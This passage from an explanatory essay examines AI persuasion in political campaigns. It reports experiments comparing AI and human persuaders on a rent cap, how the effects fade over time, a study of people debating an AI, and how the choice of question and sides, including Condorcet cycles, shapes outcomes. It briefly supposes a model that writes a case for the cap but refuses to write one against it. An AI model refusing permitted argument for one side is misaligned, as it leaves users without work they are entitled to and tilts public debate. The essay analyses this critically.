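| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, spent studying the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, none was higher than the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

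Suppose supporters of the rent cap use an AI and opponents rely on volunteers. If the net effect were the difference between the two sides' effects, a voter who heard both would end up about 8 points closer to support on the 100-point scale, or about 5 points closer if the opponents hired debating champions. This would happen even if both sides had equally good arguments. But each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader, so nobody knows whether the effects combine this way. A human opponent who speaks second might expose one of the AI's claims as false and make the voter doubt its other claims.

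Most of the effect also fades. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's advantage would therefore matter much more if it talked to voters in the week of the election than if it talked to them the previous spring.

When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. An organizer who wants a fair contest between a person and an AI could therefore give both the same limits on length and speed. However, people felt they had learned less from the slower AI, and such limits would be hard to impose on campaigns that text voters privately.

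Giving both sides access to AI would remove one kind of inequality, and could even help a small tenants' group compete with a landlords' association that can afford professional campaigners. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies would still decide which positions their models will argue for. If the best model wrote a full case for the cap but refused to write one against it, the contest would be unequal even though everyone had the same subscription.

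A voter may herself be in an unequal debate with an AI. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about issues such as voting by mail and unionization. Some defended their own view against an AI that took the opposite side, and others defended it in an essay. Those who faced the AI moved 0.43 standard deviations further toward the other side than those who wrote essays. This estimate is rough, because only 58 people were in the essay groups, and some of them had to write against their own view.

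Zhu and colleagues count this movement as a reduction in polarization. They may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish people who came to understand the other side from people who lost to a better arguer. People who had to argue against their own view, and so heard the AI defend it, moved less toward the other side. Both results would be expected if people drifted toward whatever position the AI defended. A second advocate who can argue as well as the AI may therefore protect voters more than having their own argument ready.

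### Who chooses the question and the sides

Even when two advocates have equal skill, time and strength of argument, whoever chooses what they argue about still influences the result. In the rally experiment, a few words at the start of the question changed support by 40 percentage points. A debate about the rent cap could likewise open by asking about protection for tenants or about price controls. The advocate hurt by the wording can object to it, but that takes up part of her time.

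Choosing the two sides can matter even more. Suppose the city is considering a rent cap, housing vouchers for poorer tenants, and a program to build more flats. The voters form three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cap | Vouchers | Building |
| B | Vouchers | Building | Cap |
| C | Building | Cap | Vouchers |

In a debate between the cap and vouchers, the cap wins by two to one because groups A and C prefer it. Vouchers beat building by the same margin, with the support of A and B. But building beats the cap by two to one, because B and C prefer it. Whoever chooses which two options are debated can therefore decide the winner, even if the debates are fair and nobody changes their mind. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

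Real voters may not divide so neatly, but even without a cycle, an option most people would prefer can't win if the debate leaves it out. Ireland's commission could set out the arguments for and against a constitutional amendment completely fairly, but the government had already decided what the amendment would say.

When a voter asks a chatbot for both sides of a question she has worded, the chatbot usually chooses which sides to present. If she asks whether rent control is a bad idea, she will probably get a case for it and a case against it, and vouchers may never come up. The chatbot could give her more control by first listing the alternatives and letting her choose which ones to compare, but it would still have chosen what to list. Ten proposals would also make 45 possible pairs, and she would never read comparisons of most of them.
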